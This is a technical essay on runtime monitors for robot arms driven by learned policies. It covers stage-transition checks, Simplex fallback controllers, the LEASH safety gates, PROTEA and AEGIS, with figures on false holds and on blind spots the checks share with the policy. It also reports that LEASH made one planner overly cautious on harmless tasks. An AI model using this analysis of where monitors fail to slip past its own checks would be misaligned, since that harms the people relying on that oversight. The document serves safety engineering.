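The variable "stage" records the stage the robot is allowed to be in, which can differ from the stage it appears to be in. If the fingers start to open while the permitted stage is still "reach in", the two stages conflict and the loop intervenes.

An action chunk doesn't mark where one stage ends, so the program has to detect the boundary from a concrete sign, such as a gripper command that changes from closed to open or a hand path that crosses the plane of the doorway. Someone has to choose a sign for every boundary, because the program won't check a boundary that doesn't have one.

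The loop holds if a door is swinging, because the door will soon come to rest. It also holds if the hand hides the shelf and the program can't tell whether the jar is over the edge. If a cup is standing in the jar's place, the loop refuses the transition, because waiting won't move the cup.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) notes that outdated movements can persist after the scene has changed, so the loop discards leftover movements even after it allows the transition. A robot that paused for two seconds and then resumed its old chunk would be acting on a picture of the door from before the pause.

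### How far ahead to check

If the arm keeps moving during the check, the check has to start at least

*d* = *vT* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

before the commitment point. Here *v* is the arm's speed, *T* the time from the sensor reading until the arm starts to brake, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* the possible error in position. At 20 centimetres per second, with braking at 1 metre per second squared and an error of 2 centimetres, the last two terms add up to 4 centimetres. The first term depends on the kind of check. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, report 1.5 to 2 seconds per check for a fast decision model, and about 12 seconds for a general vision-language model.

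| Check | Delay *T* | Distance *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule on a door or force sensor (assumed delay) | 0.05 s | 5 cm |
| Small network, such as RoboMonitor | 0.2 s | 8 cm |
| Fast decision model | 2 s | 44 cm |
| General vision-language model | 12 s | 2.4 m |

The slower models are clearly unsuitable for an arm that keeps moving during the check. Pausing the arm in front of the cabinet prevents it from travelling further before the result arrives, but makes the task longer. The jar task has four boundaries and takes about 20 seconds, so a 2-second check at each boundary would add 8 seconds and a 12-second check would add 48.

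A release has no approach distance, so its commitment point is the command to open the fingers. The control loop has to block that command until the check has passed.

Even when the arm is at rest, the result of a slow check is based on the scene as it was when the check began. In two seconds, a door can drift or a person can reach into the cabinet. One solution is to run the slow check first, for conditions such as whether the shelf is hot, and then run a fast check of the door's angle and the load on the wrist just before the arm moves.

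*vla.cpp* (2026) illustrates the delays caused by the policy itself. A real arm picked up a cup and dropped it in a box, carrying out chunks of 25 movements at 20 per second and waiting after each chunk for the next. The wait lasted from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, depending on the computing set-up. Checking the state of the scene during that wait could add little or no delay, but the loop would still have to cut a chunk short if a stage boundary fell inside it. In 80 rollouts, all the failures happened at the release.

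### Execution monitors and behaviour trees

Classical planning systems often include an execution monitor, which compares the state of the world with the conditions the rest of the plan requires. Before the robot releases the jar, the remaining steps are to let go, withdraw the arm and close the door. These steps require the jar to stand on the shelf, and they require the door to stay open for the withdrawal because no remaining step would open it. If a required condition does not hold, the system makes a new plan from the current state.

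Planners built on language models can work similarly. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes one that checks the result of each basic action, diagnoses failures and revises the remaining actions.

A behaviour tree puts such checks into the structure of the program. Here is part of one for the jar:

```
sequence
├─ fallback
│   ├─ is the door at its stop?
│   └─ open the door
├─ fallback
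│   ├─ is the jar inside, with its base on the shelf?
│   └─ reach in
├─ is the jar away from the edge?
└─ release the jar
```

The program goes through the tree from the top many times a second, and each part returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence runs its next part only after the previous one succeeds, while a fallback runs its next part only if the previous one fails. The robot therefore opens the door only if the door isn't already at its stop, and never releases a jar if the third test shows that the jar is at the edge.

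The common reactive kind of behavior tree rechecks earlier conditions on every pass, so it detects a door that drifts back. But if the door moves while the arm is inside the cabinet, the tree immediately switches to "open the door", and the arm may swing towards the handle with the jar still in the doorway. Returning to an earlier stage is also a transition, so the door-opening skill needs its own entry condition, that the arm is outside the cabinet, and the tree needs a branch that withdraws the arm first.

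### A trusted controller that takes over

Execution monitors and behaviour trees depend on skills that mostly work as intended, whereas the Simplex architecture is designed for a main controller that nobody has shown to be safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller runs the system. Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines.

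*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the policy. It can be an emergency brake or a slow mode. In the jar example, it could hold the arm still or back it out of the cabinet along the path it took in.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. If *K* is the set of states from which backing out works, the monitor may let the VLA carry out its next movements only if the robot will still be in *K* after those movements and any delay before the switch. For a fifteen-movement chunk that runs without interruption, every state along the chunk has to be in *K*.

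Finding that limit is the hard part, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). Its method for autonomous vehicles calculates where the vehicle could go and switches to the safe controller if those positions overlap with an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that the main controller can operate only as freely as the safe controller's certified region permits, so a cautious proof leads to more takeovers than necessary.

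Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used checks during operation instead of proving the backup controller safe in advance, and showed that the overall system stays safe in their model. Their examples were groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft. Contact is harder to model, so Simplex seems better suited to carrying the jar than to releasing it.

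Returning control to the main controller also needs a rule. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the backup stays in charge forever in the traditional design, then adds a way to return control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the return once the system is safe and stable. In the jar task, the VLA should also get a new image and pass the transition check again before taking over, since whatever caused the backup to step in may still be there.

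### LEASH and its three gates

Large general models such as GPT-6 Astra can now control a robot arm directly, by choosing its movements or calling ready-made skills. Zhu and colleagues built LEASH for such robots. It has three gates:

- The *task gate* reviews the instruction and current camera images before planning. It can end the task.
- The *action gate* reviews each movement or skill that the planner proposes, before it starts.
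- The *commit gate* reviews risky operations inside a longer skill. Code detects that the robot is about to open its gripper or pour, and pauses the skill.

Each gate gets a safety score between 0 and 1 from a decision model and permits the action if the score is above a threshold. The default model, Jev, returns scores without explanations. If the action or commit gate rejects a proposal, the planner has to propose something else or end the task.

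The threshold is 0.5 for the first two gates but only 0.3 for the commit gate. The robot therefore needs less evidence of safety to open its fingers than to start moving, although opening them is harder to undo. The commit threshold may be lower because that reduces false holds, but a higher one would make more sense for a glass jar.

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Some tasks test whether the robot refuses a harmful instruction, such as putting a phone in water. Others are closer to stage-transition hazards: a laptop lies under the direct path of a full cup, a cat jumps into a box after the robot has picked up the book that belongs there, or a pan is still hot from an earlier step. They count likely harm, such as carrying a knife over a hand, as harm. People judged the final outcomes.

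| Planner | Simulated harm, without → with LEASH | Simulated safe success | Physical harm, runs out of 13 | Physical safe success, runs out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0.0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | – | – |
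| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Harm fell for all six models. No harm occurred in the 13 physical runs, which is encouraging, but with so few runs the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 21%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gates, because LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy with 13 rules, which the baseline planners did not receive. The task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions in simulation, and the two strongest GPT planners refused the rest themselves. Testing the policy without the gates would show what the gates add, but Zhu and colleagues did not do this because of the cost.

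The action and commit gates are 98% to 100% accurate, but this counts only the actions they approved. A refused action never runs, so its result can't be observed, and the rate of false holds at these two gates is unknown. If a planner rarely proposes anything unsafe, even a gate that approves everything would score close to 100%. With the weak GPT-6 Luna as planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate.

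LEASH may make GPT-6 Astra too cautious. On tasks that require memory of earlier steps, the model caused no harm with or without LEASH, but its safe success fell from 67% to 49% when LEASH was added. Its overall safe success still rose, because refusing a harmful instruction counts as a success. On the 63 simulated tasks without harmful instructions, safe success fell slightly, from about 75% to 72%.

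The commit gate runs only when the robot opens its gripper or pours, so it never checks a robot that keeps moving a knife above someone's hand. In simulated runs with an unexpected event, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 8 of 45 without LEASH and 9 of 45 with it.

LEASH increased the average duration of a run by 1.66%, from 245 to 249 seconds, and accounted for 0.66% of the run's cost. The time increase probably understates the delay, because a task needs ten or more gate calls, which should take at least 15 seconds in total. Tasks that end early in a refusal may offset part of this in the average. The delay would matter far more for a VLA that finishes the jar task in 20 seconds than for a planner that takes four minutes.

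### PROTEA and the memory of earlier steps

A step that is harmless on its own can be dangerous because of earlier steps. For example, pouring coffee into a cup is fine unless the cup held detergent ten steps earlier. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for such cases, designed mainly to defend against tampering with a robot's plan.

PROTEA first reduces the scene description to the objects that appear in the plan. A language model then judges each step using the current state of those objects and the list of earlier steps. If the step passes, another call to the model updates the stored state, for example by recording that a cup contains detergent. If the step fails, the robot halts and makes a new plan with additional constraints.

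The step-by-step check helped some models find more harmful plans, but for three others it mainly caused false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%, while the share of harmful plans it caught stayed around 95%. The model flagged steps that only looked suspicious, such as walking towards a bin. A judge that receives the whole plan at once can often identify such a step as harmless.

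These tests used symbolic household plans and older, mostly small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. PROTEA also predicts the effect of each step instead of measuring it. If the robot fails to empty the cup, the cup will still be listed as empty in the stored state. A version for real robots should update the state from sensors.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on why the check failed and how long the robot can stay in its present state.

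| Response | Suitable case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The door is still swinging | The chance to act passes |
| Look again | The hand hides the shelf | The second image repeats the first error |
| Retry | The fingers missed the handle | Each attempt disturbs the scene |
| Undo | The arm has entered a half-open door | The way back is no longer free |
| Call a stronger policy | The usual policy keeps failing | The new policy disrupts a good run |
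| Ask a person | Nobody has told the robot whether the shelf is hot | The answer comes late or without a proper look |
| Stop | No other response is safe | The robot is holding something dangerous |

Waiting after a failed check can itself be unsafe. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes tasks in which an intervention works only within a certain period, such as turning off the heat before milk boils over. Every hold therefore needs a time limit based on the physical process. For a slipping jar, the limit may be a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a stored reflex, such as gripping harder, but too short to capture another image.

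Retrying can also weaken the check because each new version of an unsafe movement is another chance for a wrong approval, as with repeated questions to a completion judge. Under LEASH's safety policy, the planner should not resubmit an unchanged action. Limiting the number of attempts is safer, because an unsafe action with small changes could still be wrongly approved.

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested switching to a stronger policy when failure seemed likely. A small VLA controlled a simulated arm, and a probe predicted failure from the VLA's internal signals. When the predicted risk was high, π0.5 took over at the next chunk boundary for at least three chunks. The project's page, KAIKAKU's *A Backup Reflex for Physical AI*, reports that the small policy alone failed in 646 of 700 episodes and that switching rescued 65 of those (10.1%). Switching the same amount without the probe rescued 30,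 so the timing helped. However, going back and replanning with the small policy rescued more of the failures (15.5%) than switching did.

Interventions can also ruin runs that were going well. AEGIS did this in 10 of the 54 episodes that the small policy would have won. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple test. Let *p* be the failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failures that intervention rescues and *d* the share of successes it disrupts. Intervention raises the success rate only if

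*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

For AEGIS, *r* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.19, so intervention helps only if the policy fails in more than about 65% of runs. The policy tested failed in 92%, so intervention helped. If the same rates applied to a policy that fails in 20% of runs, success would fall by about 13 percentage points. The rates would probably change with a better policy, but a good result with a weak policy doesn't show that the same response is worth using with a strong one.

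Vasudev and colleagues found such losses in software agents. Their failure predictor was very good, with an AUC of 0.94, yet intervening cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. They recommend a 50-task trial before deployment. For safety, the trial should measure harm as well as success, because preventing one burn can justify several unnecessary task failures. Kim and colleagues list uncertainty-triggered intervention among the immature parts of the field.

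### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping removes the danger from the arm's own movement, but gravity, heat and other moving objects can still cause harm. A robot that freezes with a hot pan in its gripper may be holding it over a plastic bowl or next to a child. If it freezes halfway through releasing a jar, the jar may fall because the grip has loosened before the shelf supports it. An arm that stops in a doorway can be hit by the door.

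The designer should therefore choose a safe end state for each stage. For the pan, this could be resting on the nearest heatproof surface that the robot has already checked. For the half-released jar, the robot should close its fingers if the jar is still between them, and otherwise keep still to avoid knocking it. The next stage should begin only if the robot can reach that stage's safe state. If no heatproof surface is free, the transition check should stop the robot from picking up the pan.

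IEC 60204-1, a standard for electrical equipment on machinery, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after a controlled stop. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. These categories describe power and motion, so they don't determine whether a load is safe. After a category 0 stop, a magnetic gripper that needs current to hold would drop the pan, but a gripper that a spring keeps closed would still hold it.

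ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops, on power loss and on holding a position. But its scope excludes household and other service robots, as well as inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal. The second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers complete industrial applications, including grippers, and includes a hot metal bolt as an example of a small but harmful load. Although the standard was not written for home robots, it gives useful guidance for one with a hot pan.

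According to IBF Solutions, the second part requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain can trigger. By default, the protective stop must reach performance level d or the comparable safety integrity level 2, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Learned transition checks fall far short of this. A robot that repeats the 20-second jar task continuously crosses 720 boundaries an hour. If 2% are hazardous and the check misses a tenth of those, it misses more than one hazard an hour. The two figures measure different kinds of failure, but the gap is so large that a learned check can only supplement a certified stop.

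### Mostly false holds

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false holds if hazards are rare. Suppose 2% of boundaries are hazardous, and the check catches 90% of the hazards but also holds at 5% of the safe boundaries. Out of 1,000 boundaries, 20 are hazardous and the check catches 18. It also holds at 49 of the 980 safe ones. The share of holds that are warranted is

18 / (18 + 49) = 27%.

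| Hazards caught | Safe boundaries held | Holds per 1,000 boundaries | Warranted holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 99% | 5% | 69 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 23 | 79% |

Catching more hazards saves jars but barely changes the chance that a given hold is correct, while reducing false holds raises that chance considerably. At the original rates, about 40% of runs with ten boundaries would contain at least one false hold, if the errors are independent.

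If every hold calls a person, the operator soon learns that "continue" is the right answer almost three times out of four, and can be expected to start approving holds without looking. If the operator wrongly approves half of the warranted holds, the system's detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, even though the check itself works as well as before.

The robot can resolve many holds itself by looking again from another camera. Suppose the second look clears four out of five false holds and wrongly clears one in twenty real hazards. For every 1,000 boundaries, the operator then gets 27 calls instead of 67, and 64% of those calls are for real hazards, but the system catches one fewer hazard on average.

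An operator can answer "Continue?" without looking at the jar, so a better prompt is "Is any part of the base over the edge?", shown next to a close-up of the jar. Some conditions should have no override. Under the safety policy in LEASH, a user's approval doesn't cancel a hard safety constraint.

Instructing a monitor to report failures less readily is a risky way to reduce false holds. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) receives about one image a second, with instructions not to report a failure unless the robot is unlikely to finish in time. That makes sense for a slow robot that may only look stuck, but before a release, the robot should hold if the monitor's result is uncertain.

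### Checks that share the policy's blind spots

A check adds little if it fails in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy misjudges the shelf's edge in 2% of releases, and the check misses 10% of these errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the policy's error, 0.2% of releases go wrong unnoticed. But suppose half of the policy's errors come from glare that also fools the check. Then the unnoticed share is

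2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 1.1%,

more than five times as high.

LEASH has some of this overlap because its gates and planner use the same cameras and the same written policy, so both lack any rule the written policy omits. AEGIS has more overlap because its probe reads signals inside the robot policy whose failures it predicts. The probe can detect that the robot policy is in trouble, but perhaps not that it is confidently wrong about the edge.

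A second model from another company can still make the same mistake as the first if both receive the same blurred image. For the jar, a switch on the door, a load sensor in the wrist and a depth camera aimed at the shelf would fail for different reasons. To find out how much the errors overlap, a developer can collect cases in which the policy was wrong and measure how often the check misses them, instead of relying on the check's accuracy over all runs.
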